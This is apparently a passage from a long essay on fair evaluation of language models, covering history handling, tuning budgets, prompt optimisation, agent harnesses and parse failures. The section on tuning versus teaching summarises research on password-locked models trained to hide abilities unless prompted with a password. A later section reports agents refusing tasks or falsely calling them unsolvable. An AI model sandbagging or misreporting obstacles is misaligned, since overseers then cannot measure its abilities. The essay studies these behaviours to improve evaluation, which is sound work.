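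*MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which tested older models, found that the source of the replies in the history had an even larger effect. In one group of tasks, models had to use information from earlier in the conversation, such as a list of labels. With its own replies in the history, Mixtral-Instruct-8x7B scored 3.21 out of 10 on these tasks, compared with 9.71 for GPT-4. When both models were given the same correct, human-checked replies, Mixtral scored 7.11 and GPT-4 scored 9.89, which narrowed the gap from 6.5 points to 2.8.

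Both gaps are valid, but they measure different things. If each model builds its own history, one early mistake can lower every later score, as it would in a real conversation. But the models then face different conversations, so their later scores don't measure how well each would handle the same situation. If the earlier replies are fixed, every model answers from the same starting point, but the scores leave out the effect of its own earlier mistakes.

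### When earlier turns help

*MT-Eval* found that most models did worse in conversations than on equivalent single prompts. Llama-2-chat-13B's average score fell from 7.55 to 5.47, and GPT-4's from 9.17 to 8.84. But Kwan and colleagues also showed that earlier turns can improve a model's answers when the replies in them are correct.

Five models sorted documents into categories, either with no conversation history or after four or nine earlier turns. Each earlier turn contained a different document and a category for it. These categories were either correct or random. The table shows the percentage of documents each model sorted correctly.

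| Model | No history | Correct earlier labels | Random earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93 | 98 | 89 |
| Mixtral-Instruct-8x7B | 88 | 95 | 57 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 94 | 96 | 75 |
| Qwen-chat-14B | 94 | 94 | 69 |
| Vicuna-13B | 75 | 81 | 45 |

Correct labels helped four models and made no difference to the fifth. They served as worked examples, even though the labeled documents were otherwise unrelated to the new one. Random labels hurt every model, and the harm grew with the number of labels. GPT-4 scored 96% after four turns with random labels and 82% after nine.

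The variety of the examples also mattered. When all the earlier documents came from a single category, which was never the right one for the new document, Vicuna-13B's accuracy fell to 70% and Qwen-chat-14B's to 86%, even though the earlier documents were all labeled correctly. A safety classifier or chat model that labels a stream of messages in one long conversation could have the same problem, since ten harmless messages in a row would give it ten examples of the same answer. Starting a new conversation for each item avoids this, but it doesn't suit a test meant to measure how the model behaves in a long session.

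The position of old turns also affects whether they lower a model's score. Kwan and colleagues added six unrelated turns to conversations about a document. Vicuna-13B's score fell from 6.62 to 5.56 when these turns came between the document and the questions, and to 5.89 when they came before the document. Mistral-Instruct-7B's score fell by 0.45 when the turns came after the document but rose by 0.30 when they came before it. GPT-4's score changed little in either position. An evaluator who has to add unrelated turns should therefore put them in the same place for every model.

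### The same examples in two formats

The differences so far have come mainly from content, but Li and Ni (2026) provide evidence about format in *Measured or Real?*. They tested 15 small open-weight models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on the 2,365 four-option questions in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Each model answered both without examples and with two solved examples placed before the question. They used four wordings of the instructions and four orders of the answer options.

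Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points without examples but trailed it by 16.6 points with the two examples. Llama's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 67.7%, while Qwen2-1.5B's stayed at about 84–85%.

Unreadable answers can't explain the drop, because Li and Ni scored the probabilities of the four option letters instead of written answers.

They then gave four of the models the same two examples as earlier chat turns. Each question became a user message, and the correct letter became the assistant's reply. The next table shows the average accuracy over the four wordings, with the answer options in their original order.

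| Model | No examples | Examples pasted into the prompt | Examples as chat turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 67% | 89% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68% | 54% | 73% |
| Falcon3-3B | 86% | 88% | 88% |

When the examples were presented as chat turns, they no longer hurt Llama-3.2-3B and clearly helped the two smallest models. An evaluator who tried only the pasted version would have concluded that examples confuse these models. Falcon3-3B did equally well with both formats.

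The wording of the instructions also mattered a lot. The pasted examples lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 10 to 12 points with three of the wordings and by 51 points with the fourth. When the examples were given as chat turns, its accuracy was about 89% with every wording. The damage therefore came from a particular combination of examples, wording and chat template. Li and Ni don't establish why that combination is so harmful.

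Llama-3.2-3B would probably regain its lead over Qwen2-1.5B if both received the examples as chat turns. But Li and Ni didn't rerun Qwen2-1.5B in that format, and it would need to gain only about five points to catch up. Qwen2.5-0.5B gained that much over its score with no examples.

The problem affected more than one pair of models and more than one benchmark. Across ARC-Easy and three other benchmarks, adding the pasted examples reversed the order of 16 of the 270 pairs that Li and Ni compared. Fifteen of these involved Llama-3.2-3B, and the other included Qwen2.5-0.5B, which also lost accuracy with pasted examples. Li and Ni therefore recommend comparing models within each prompt setting instead of averaging across settings.

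This is only indirect evidence about flattened transcripts, because solved questions differ from a real conversation. But it shows that moving the same content from one message into separate ones can change a score by more than 20 points. It is also consistent with the mathematics study in *Programs-of-Layers*, where some of the best prompts with a chat template presented the worked example as an earlier exchange.

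### Saved reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and software often stores that reasoning separately from the visible reply. Keeping every visible message in the history therefore doesn't guarantee that the model receives its earlier reasoning.

Keeping the reasoning matters most when a model works in several steps with tools. Suppose the railway's assistant reasons that the passenger wants the cheapest Sunday train and that it should check seats before changing the booking, then calls a search function. If the software then sends the model only the call and the search results, the model has to work out its plan again and may change the booking before checking the seats.

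MiniMax (2025), the developer of the open-weight model M2, measured this effect by running the model on five benchmarks, once with the reasoning from earlier steps in the history and once without it.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² | Customer service with tools | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant | 75.7 | 67.9 |
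| xBench | Search and professional tasks | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in software | 69.4 | 67.2 |

The losses range from 2.2 points to 23, so an evaluator can't correct for dropped reasoning by adding a fixed amount to the score. If another model scored 75 on Tau², M2 would lead it by 12 points with its reasoning kept and trail it by 11 with its reasoning dropped. MiniMax gives no margins of error, and the 2.2-point loss on SWE-bench Verified could be chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the larger losses.

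M2's training helps explain why it depends on this text. According to MiniMax's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company fine-tuned M2 on examples in which reasoning alternates with tool calls and their results. A history without the reasoning is therefore further from M2's native format. The reinforcement learning described in the report allowed for software that shortens or rewrites the history, which could make the models in the series more tolerant of missing text. The report's account of the training doesn't separate the effect of missing reasoning from the effect of other trimming.

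The software can lose the reasoning without producing an error. Many programs call models through OpenAI's Chat Completions interface or a copy of it. As MiniMax explained in November 2025, the standard version had no way to send reasoning back in later requests. A typical program saves the visible text and the tool call, adds the tool's result and sends these back to the model. The request is still valid without the reasoning, so the model answers as usual and the only symptom is a lower score.

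MiniMax's own version of the interface returns the reasoning in a separate field, "reasoning_details", which the program has to copy into the next request. Anthropic's interface also supports sending the reasoning back, but MiniMax found that many applications didn't do this. In MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* (2025), a member of the M2 team attributes much of the feedback about disappointing performance to people accidentally discarding the reasoning. Removing it was common practice with simpler reasoning models, so a harness that suited those models could put M2 at a disadvantage.

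M2 dates from October 2025, and its results don't show how much other models depend on saved reasoning. Developers may also change what their interfaces accept, so an evaluator should look up the current rule for each model. The evaluator should then inspect the second request in a task that uses tools, because the first request has no earlier reasoning to lose. If the interface hides the reasoning, the evaluator can check that the request includes the documented field or identifier for restoring it.

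### Choosing what to keep

Whether history helps depends mainly on what the next answer needs and on the quality of the earlier replies. In *Lost in Conversation*, the user supplies every fact and the model's early replies are often wrong guesses, so removing those replies helps. In ordinary conversations, many messages refer to the assistant's earlier replies, so removing them all usually does some harm. In *MT-Eval*, correct labels improved later answers, while random labels made them worse.

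The result for M2 is compatible with this. Reasoning in the middle of a task contains a plan that the model still needs, whereas a premature answer to a mathematics problem is no longer useful. Training may also make models differ in how much they rely on each kind of text.

For an evaluator who is setting up a comparison, this suggests the following rules:

- Give a specialised model the history its developer documents, even if the chat model gets a shorter one.
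- Start a general-purpose chat model with the full history in separate messages. If it has to play the user or judge the conversation, try a flattened transcript with an appended instruction as well, and choose between them on a development set.
- When the test is about a planned product, copy the product's way of storing and shortening conversations, and let each model build on its own replies.
- When the test is about skill at a particular turn, give every model the same earlier replies and check them for mistakes. Report who or what wrote them.
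- Use user turns only when the user's messages contain everything needed for the answer. Before using the last exchange or a summary, check a sample of conversations for references to earlier details.
- Keep a summary's author the same as in actual use. A perfect summary can remove the difficulty that the test is meant to measure.
- Try worked examples as earlier chat turns before deciding that a model does worse with examples.
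- Return saved reasoning as the developer specifies, even if the rival model doesn't need it.

If a chat model scores poorly with the full history, a quick check is to rerun the same tasks with user turns only. Şenol's 48 problems were enough to detect a 21-point difference for GPT-4o-mini, but not a 10-point difference for Llama-4 Scout. A test this small can reveal a serious problem with the history, but it can't rule out a smaller problem that would still change a close ranking.

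## Giving each model comparable tuning effort

A comparison of ability is fair only if the evaluator puts equal effort into finding a good setup for each model. This requires a tuning budget, which limits the work that goes into improving each setup. The evaluator has to decide how to measure that work.

### What an evaluator can equalise

Prompts are the easiest part of tuning effort to count, and an evaluator can fix their number in advance. But twenty prompts help a model less when its format leaves little to change. In the train example, the evaluator could write twenty quite different instructions for the chat model, but UserLM-8b takes only a short statement of the passenger's goal. Its twenty prompts would all say, in different words, that someone wants to move a booking.

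Equal compute, counted in tokens or model calls, suits software that searches for prompts automatically, but the result still depends on how well the software searches. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) gave six search methods the same small budget. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, the best method scored 74.3 and another, GEPA, scored 54.3.

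Staff time includes work that the other two measures miss, such as reading outputs and finding out why they failed. Its weakness is that people learn as they go, so the second model benefits from the hours spent on the first. Specialist organisations don't always spend equal time on each model. Starace (2026) points out in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning its software for two of the models in one major study and less on the others.

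The evaluator can also keep working on each model until the gains stop. This might take an afternoon for one model and two weeks for the other, but both should end up near their best, so this approach suits a question about ability better than a fixed allowance does. It is hard to tell when the gains have stopped, though. On 100 items, a three-point improvement could easily be chance, and an evaluator who has run out of ideas can wrongly conclude that the model has reached its limit.

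None of these measures is neutral when one model has already been tuned to the task. Microsoft's researchers trained UserLM-8b on more than a million samples before any evaluator wrote a prompt for it. If only the evaluator's work counts, both models get twenty prompts' worth of adaptation, but UserLM-8b also has its earlier training. The developer's work can't be measured in the same unit as the evaluator's, and counting it would also include the chat model's general training, which probably cost far more but had little to do with imitating users.

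The purpose of the comparison can determine whether training counts as tuning effort. Someone choosing between two finished models can ignore the cost of training, which is already spent, but someone deciding whether to build a specialised model has to include the cost of both the data and the training. In the second case, the chat model's prompt should also draw on the same data, for instance through worked examples. Naous and colleagues partly did this by using WildChat conversations to choose the prompt for their chat models.

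### METR's guidelines and AISI's checklist

METR published guidelines for this kind of work in 2024. The evaluator tunes the setup on a development suite of tasks and then runs the model on a separate test suite. After some basic work, such as giving the model suitable tools, the evaluator reads the failures on the development suite and sorts them into three groups:

- Spurious failures have a simple fix that would work on almost any task. An example is a bug that cuts off part of the instructions.
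- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical idea.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix that could cause trouble elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could harm its work on other tasks.

The evaluator can stop tuning after fixing every spurious failure and dealing with all other major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, dealing with the five most important is enough. This rule is useful in a comparison because it gives both models the same end point, however much work each one takes.

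METR's guidelines allow evaluators to repair a spurious failure even on the test suite, or to count the run as a success. METR wrote the guidelines for safety tests, where overestimating a model's abilities is the safer mistake. In a ranking, these corrections favour whichever model's failures the evaluator reads more closely, so the evaluator should read both models' failures equally thoroughly and apply the same rule to each.

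METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are well known. It calls its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) followed in July 2025 with a checklist, which it summarised in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. METR's guidelines are mainly about interpreting failures, while much of the checklist concerns experimental design. Researchers following it set a baseline, run a pilot study, choose the type of analysis and keep test data out of the tuning. They also report attempts that didn't work, so colleagues don't repeat them. For prompts and tools, they fix glaring failures and work through the known prompting techniques, but AISI treats some of this as a craft whose norms are still changing.

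AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would. If gains of that size are typical, unequal tuning could hide the difference between a model and its successor. AISI also finds that current elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, which is a reason to tune each model separately.

### The best of twenty prompts

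Trying many prompts creates a problem of its own, called selection bias. Suppose that two models both have a true accuracy of 60%, and that the evaluator has 100 test items. The standard error of one score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 points. The evaluator gives model A one prompt, tries 20 equally good prompts on model B and reports B's highest score. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. B's reported score will therefore be about

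> 60 + 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 69

B seems to lead by nine points, although the models are equally good.

In practice the 20 scores aren't independent, because an item that is hard with one prompt is usually hard with the others. If ρ is the correlation between the scores from any two prompts, the expected excess is

> excess ≈ m × 4.9 × √(1 − ρ)

where m is the average maximum for that number of draws. If any two prompts give the same result, right or wrong, on 88% of the items, then ρ is 0.75 and the excess is half as large.

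| Prompts tried | Excess with independent errors | Excess with 88% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 12.3 | 6.1 |

Trying 20 prompts on each model doesn't necessarily cancel the bias. If the chat model's prompts vary widely and the specialised model's are nearly identical, luck will inflate the chat model's best score more.

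The remedy is to choose the prompt on a development set and score it on fresh items. B's chosen prompt would still get about 69% on the 100 development items, but the luck behind that score won't carry over to fresh items, where its expected score is 60%, the same as A's. A single test can still be off by several points, but it is about as likely to be too low as too high.

A larger development set also leads to better choices. Suppose the 20 prompts differ in true accuracy, with a standard deviation of 3 points around 60%, and their errors are independent. The prompt that scores highest on 100 development items will score about 71% on them but have a true accuracy of about 63%. With 400 items, the winner's true accuracy rises to about 64%. The best prompt has a true accuracy of nearly 66%, so the evaluator will often miss it even with 400 items.

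In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which includes nine countries and the European Union, recommends splitting the items into three sets. Evaluators should experiment freely on two to five items, tune on 70–80% and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. NAAIMES calls tuning on the items used for the reported score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and how the score moved.

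The percentages are only a starting point, and NAAIMES notes that the absolute size of the sets matters more. With 500 items, they would leave 100 to 150 for the final score, which gives a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points at 60% accuracy. An evaluator who expects a close result should keep more items for the test. Evaluators also need to split conversation data by conversation instead of by message, because two messages from the same conversation share a person, a goal and a style.

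### Automatic prompt optimisation

An evaluator can use software to search for each model's prompt, which at least applies the same procedure to every model. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* for HELM, a collection of benchmarks that usually gives every model the same fixed prompt. They used DSPy, a program that searches over the instructions and examples in a prompt.

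The team compared HELM's prompt with four others on seven benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and medicine. The first put HELM's instruction into DSPy's layout, and the second also asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought). The other two added worked examples. The software ran each model on training items and kept the ones the model answered correctly, along with its reasoning. It then tried sets of up to three of these examples and chose the set that scored highest on separate validation items. The second of these methods, MIPROv2, also had a language model propose new instructions and used earlier results to decide which combinations to try next. Neither search used the test items.

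The table shows the average percentage scores over the seven benchmarks.

| Prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's fixed prompt | 64.8 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 70.9 |
| DSPy layout | 65.1 | 61.7 | 59.7 | 73.2 |
| With chain-of-thought | 69.4 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| With chosen examples | 69.3 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 73.1 |
| With examples and new instructions (MIPROv2) | 69.8 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 73.1 |

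Asking for reasoning produced nearly all of the improvement. It raised the average over the four models from 64.9% to 68.5%, and the two searches reached only 68.6%. It added 164 tokens to each prompt, compared with about 1,700 to 1,800 for the prompts with examples. o3 Mini was the exception, because it already reasons before it answers and gained only from the new layout. A fixed prompt without reasoning had therefore made o3 Mini's lead over Claude look like 6 points when it was closer to 3.

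Aali and colleagues report that rankings changed on three of the seven benchmarks when each model got its best prompt. The new order is clear only on GSM8K, where GPT-4o went from 3 points behind Gemini to more than 6 points ahead. On a set of medical calculations, Claude made up a 13-point deficit but finished only 0.6 points ahead of o3 Mini, well within the margin of error. The team also picked each model's best prompt by test score, so these comparisons contain a little of the selection bias described above. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, a later version of the study, reports ranking changes on five benchmarks.

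These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Most newer models reason by default, so they may gain as little from chain-of-thought as o3 Mini did. A longer prompt search could still help on hard tasks with unusual rules. Sadjoli and colleagues, who found large changes in rankings, recommend optimising prompts as a standard step in evaluating models for applications. However, they used only one "critic" model to guide the search, and another critic might have found better prompts for different models.

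Trying one model's optimised prompt on a rival can also show that the rival got too little tuning. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took the best prompt found for each of seven models and gave it, unchanged, to the others. The prompt for Jev 1.13 improved all seven other models at chess puzzles. It even raised DeepSeek V4 Pro above the best score from DeepSeek's own search, so that search had missed a better prompt. Flash Lite's prompt produced the largest gain on its own model but made five others worse. The study picked the prompts by a single run on the test puzzles, so luck may have inflated the gains on the original models.

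Testing each model on the development set with the other's best prompt takes little extra work. If a model does better with the other's prompt, the search for its own prompt should continue. This test is less informative when comparing a chat model with a specialised one, because the wrong format alone can make a prompt fail. A change in content, such as a clearer definition of a label, can still be worth copying from one format to the other.

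### Soft prompts

A search over wording can take a long time to fix a simple format problem. Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, use brief training instead. A language model turns every input token into a vector before processing it. Soft-prompt tuning places a few extra vectors in front of these:

> input = [S ; E(X)]

E(X) stands for the vectors of the ordinary prompt, and S for ten new vectors that don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts only S to make the benchmark's correct answers more likely, and the model stays fixed. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the ten vectors contain about 0.0006% as many values as the model has parameters. Training takes 80 steps and uses about 640 examples from the benchmark's training data. In a blog post about the work, Erkan says this takes about a minute and a half.

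The method is meant mainly for base models, which can often work out the right answer but don't present it in the format the benchmark requires. In Erkan's example, a base model correctly works out that a girl has 16 seashells, but then repeats the question and keeps writing, so the scoring program never finds the answer in the expected format.

To see what the training changed, the team scored format and knowledge separately on seven models and seven datasets. For multiple-choice questions, knowledge meant giving the correct option the highest probability. For open questions, another language model checked whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the response. Training raised the share of correctly formatted answers to 90–100%, while the knowledge scores stayed flat. The models learned multiple-choice formats in about 40 training steps and open ones in about 80. Erkan and colleagues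 found that models already trained beyond the base stage could benefit too.

This comes close to a neutral budget, because every model gets the same number of vectors, steps and examples. A specialised model that already writes the right format will gain little, because the format was barely lowering its score. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an evaluator comparing UserLM-8b with a chat model that runs only on its developer's servers could train vectors only for UserLM-8b. It also works best where format and ability are separate. For a model that imitates a passenger, writing "sunday if theres seats" instead of a polite full sentence is part of the task, so vectors that taught this style would give other models some of the ability that the specialised model was trained for.

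### When tuning becomes teaching

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so it can bring out an ability that prompts miss or add one the model didn't have.

Greenblatt (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested the first possibility on models with known hidden abilities. These models had been trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations without the password was often enough to recover the hidden ability fully. Fine-tuning on one ability could also unlock others, even those behind a different password. Fine-tuning may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example because the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing them.

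A specialised model given a generic prompt is in a similar position, with its native format acting as the password. For example, Augur's fine-tuned Qwen3-32B might recover from its 0% score after training on a few examples in the generic format. The comparison has limits because fine-tuning created the locks in Greenblatt's models and may be unusually good at removing them.

Several observations can help show whether training has revealed an ability or taught it. A large gain from a few examples points to an ability that was already there, especially if a measure of knowledge that ignores format doesn't change. A gain that spreads to tasks unlike the training examples also points to an existing ability, as when training on one password unlocked another. By contrast, the optimised prompts in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* raised scores by an average of 7.1 points on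 the task they were written for and lowered them by 0.3 on others, as expected of instructions that mainly supply information about one task. The evaluator can also train a model known to lack the ability on the same examples. If that model improves as much, the examples are teaching the ability rather than revealing it.

The boundary isn't sharp, and it doesn't always matter. Augur's label definitions taught the chat models something new, but they also made the comparison fairer. In a safety test, an ability that a model can learn from a few hundred examples is a concern if people who might misuse the model could train it the same way. METR's guidelines are therefore meant to measure what a model could do after plausible improvements.

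The distinction matters most when an evaluator is comparing prompting with specialisation. If the evaluator fine-tunes the chat model on the WildChat data used to train UserLM-8b, they create a second user simulator. Comparing the two would mostly test the original models and the training methods, rather than whether a prompted chat model is good enough.

### Tuning an agent's harness

For agents, tuning includes the harness (often called a scaffold), which also runs the model's tool calls. Anthropic and OpenAI optimised their harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, for their own models, so those models might score lower in a general harness.

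In February 2026, METR tested this on two models. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It had measured GPT-5 with Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one. METR then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

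To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR recalculated the results on bootstrap samples, which are random redraws from the original data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but the difference isn't significant.

METR gave the product harnesses a reasonable chance. It read the runs where they did much worse than its own harnesses, and corrected the scores where right answers had been marked wrong because of a stray space or line break. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task. When its performance in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off within that limit, METR tried 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. However, METR's own harnesses may have had a slight advantage. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, and that GPT-5 did better with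 Triframe, so each product was compared with whichever of the two seemed to suit its model better.

METR also used the two products outside their normal setting, which matters because a harness, like a prompt, suits some situations better than others. Their developers built them for people who check in on the work, but METR's tasks had no user. GPT-5 in Codex still often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted.

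Starace found much larger effects on GAIA, whose questions require web searches, files and several steps. The study ran five models in three harnesses: ReAct, one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that wrote a full plan before starting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These scores exclude runs that failed because of a software fault. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap between Opus 4.7's best and worst harness from 28 points to 14.

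The choice of harness could change a comparison between developers. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Opus 4.7 on the harder questions by about 13 points when both used ReAct, but by 2 when each used its best harness. All three Claude models scored 19 to 28 points higher with the three-role harness than with ReAct once the faulty runs were excluded, but the three-role harness had no clear benefit for Gemini or GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but this was wrong for the harder questions.

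Part of the gap comes from the tools. The ReAct version had a web browser instead of the others' search function, and it lacked their text editor. Starace also ran every model without its reasoning mode, which may have made a written plan more valuable than usual. METR compared mature harnesses on its own task suite, so the two results don't contradict each other. A developer's own harness may be little better than a good general one, while a basic setup with poorer tools can greatly lower some models' scores. Starace also cites work by Ndzomga on 33 harnesses in which the scores shifted but the order of the models stayed stable, so large effects on scores don't always change the ranking.

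Agents also need a budget for the tokens they can use on each task. Giving every model the same cap can be unfair, because AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that newer models gain more from a higher one. Raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. In AISI's tests of hacking skills, one recent model's time horizon, measured at 80% reliability, grew from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. A low cap cuts off the longest tasks first, so it most underestimates the models that could have finished them.

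*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the source of these results, used the same three methods for every model. Each attempt had 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the history grew beyond 130,000 tokens, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier turns. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if another model judged three in a row to be equivalent.

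Few evaluators can afford token budgets that large, and they don't always need to. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. An evaluator can rerun a sample of the tasks with a token cap several times higher. If neither model improves, the original cap is high enough. If only one does, the cap was affecting the comparison.

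## Telling a format failure from a missing ability

A model can still score low after careful tuning, either because it lacks the ability or because something in the setup hides it. To find out which, the evaluator can start by examining existing outputs, since this takes less work than checks that need new runs.

### Reading the failures

The evaluator can draw about 30 failed outputs per model at random and read them in full. If one cause accounts for a tenth of the failures, the chance that the sample misses it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Most failures belong to one of five types:

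- Parse failure: the scoring program can't match the output to an allowed answer. For example, a safety classifier writes "not safe" when the program accepts only "unsafe".
- Wrong role: the model should write as the train passenger but offers to change the booking.
- Early stopping: the output reaches the length limit, or an agent gives up.
- Refusal: the model declines the task.
- Real error: the output is readable, complete and wrong.

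Only real errors are direct evidence of a missing ability, and even they can come from a prompt that leaves out a definition.

The other types can be common. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examined 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises by agents based on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages stated that the task was unsolvable with the information provided. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a call in every turn. A pass rate counts all these attempts as failures, just like real errors.

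An agent may also be right to give up, because the task itself may be faulty. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, where an agent helps a simulated airline customer. Nine had an answer key that contradicted the policy given to the agent, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The benchmark measures the share of tasks that an agent solves in all five attempts. Without the faulty tasks, the average for 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that they averaged under 2% on the faulty ones. The remaining tasks may also be somewhat easier, because the researchers used very low success rates as one sign of a fault, but the researchers checked each suspect task by hand.

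Some failures have nothing to do with the model's answer. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), the scoring program couldn't read 8.2% of responses, mostly because of empty outputs and failed requests. An evaluator should rerun these items before scoring them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists signs of a fault in the environment during agent tests, such as "command not found" messages, connection timeouts and shortened tool outputs.

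Reading the wrong answers can also confirm that a low score mostly reflects missing ability. *KLEAR* (2026) sorted 5,808 wrong answers from Korean-language tests. About 5% were missing or invalid outputs, 6% came from defective questions, and 89% reflected missing knowledge or a failure to apply it.

Wrong-role outputs are harder to interpret. When a chat model prompted to write as a user slips back into the assistant's role, as several of those tested by Naous and colleagues did, it may be unable to write as a user, or the prompt may not get it to. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) directly shifted Qwen3.5-9B's internal activations towards the pattern that appeared when the model reflected on a conversation from the user's side. Its score on a five-point scale of how closely its requests resembled a real user's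 rose from 1.5 to 3.8, higher than when a prompt asked for a user-like message. The model could evidently write in this style, and the prompt hadn't fully brought it out.

The same method did little to improve a different skill, predicting the exact turn at which a real user would leave. The model was right in 4.4% of conversations without the method and at most 5.9% with it. This fits a missing ability better than a format failure, although the moment when someone leaves may be hard to predict. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on this test, was right in only 10.7% of conversations.

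### Accuracy with and without unreadable outputs

The next check requires only counting the unreadable outputs. The evaluator reports accuracy both over all items and over readable outputs alone, as Khedar and colleagues did for Augur. If the two figures are close, parse failures can't explain a low score, but if they are far apart, neither reliably measures ability.

Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and models A and B can each answer 45 of the easy questions and 15 of the hard ones correctly. The program can read all of A's outputs. B uses the right format on the easy questions but rambles on the hard ones, so the program can read only ten of its outputs on the hard questions, three of which are correct.

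| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Readable outputs | 100 | 60 |
| Readable and correct | 60 | 48 |
| Accuracy over all items | 60% | 48% |
| Accuracy over readable outputs | 60% | 80% |

B is 12 points behind on the first measure and 20 points ahead on the second. The second measure is misleading because most of B's readable outputs are answers to easy questions.

If the evaluator checks B's 40 unreadable outputs by hand and finds 12 correct answers, B's score rises to its true value of 60%. When there are too many outputs to check, the evaluator can still give limits for B's score, which would be 48% if every unreadable output were wrong and 88% if every one were right. The evaluator can also compare the models only on questions where both gave readable answers. A and B would then both score about 80%, correctly showing a tie, but the comparison would mostly cover the easy questions.

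Parse failures often depend on question difficulty. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching parser failed on 5% of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's answers to ARC-Easy and 47% of its answers to the harder MMLU-Pro. Failures can also depend on how clear-cut a question is. The parser in *AMEL* (2026) couldn't find a yes or no in 22% of replies from Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% from Qwen3 30B. Both models tended to write conditional answers beginning with phrases like "This depends on". If those replies were dropped, the remaining questions would probably be the ones with more obvious answers.

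The rate of unreadable replies can vary with the condition being tested. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) tested whether clues about a person's identity affect housing recommendations. GPT-5.6-Luna's replies were unreadable in 4.7% of cases without a clue and 2.4% with one of the names used as clues. If the unreadable replies differ from the rest, dropping them could create or hide an effect of the name.

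Sometimes it barely matters whether unreadable replies are left out or counted as wrong. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) had models sort 38,377 scanned documents into 16 categories. Mistral 7B gave unreadable replies for 2,771 of them and gpt-oss-20b for nine. Removing these replies raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points under each of three prompts but didn't change which prompt was best. With more missing data, the conclusion can be much less certain. *MIRROR* (2026) measured how much a change of conditions reduced one kind of failure. The reduction was 73% when missing outputs were left out and 56% when they were counted as wrong. Under a looser assumption about them, it could be anywhere from 12% to 78%.

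### Is the scoring too strict?

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured how much scores depend on the prompt wrapper, the text around a question that sets its layout and the form of the answer. The study defines two measures for each model and task. If A is the accuracy with a given wrapper and P is the share of readable answers, they are

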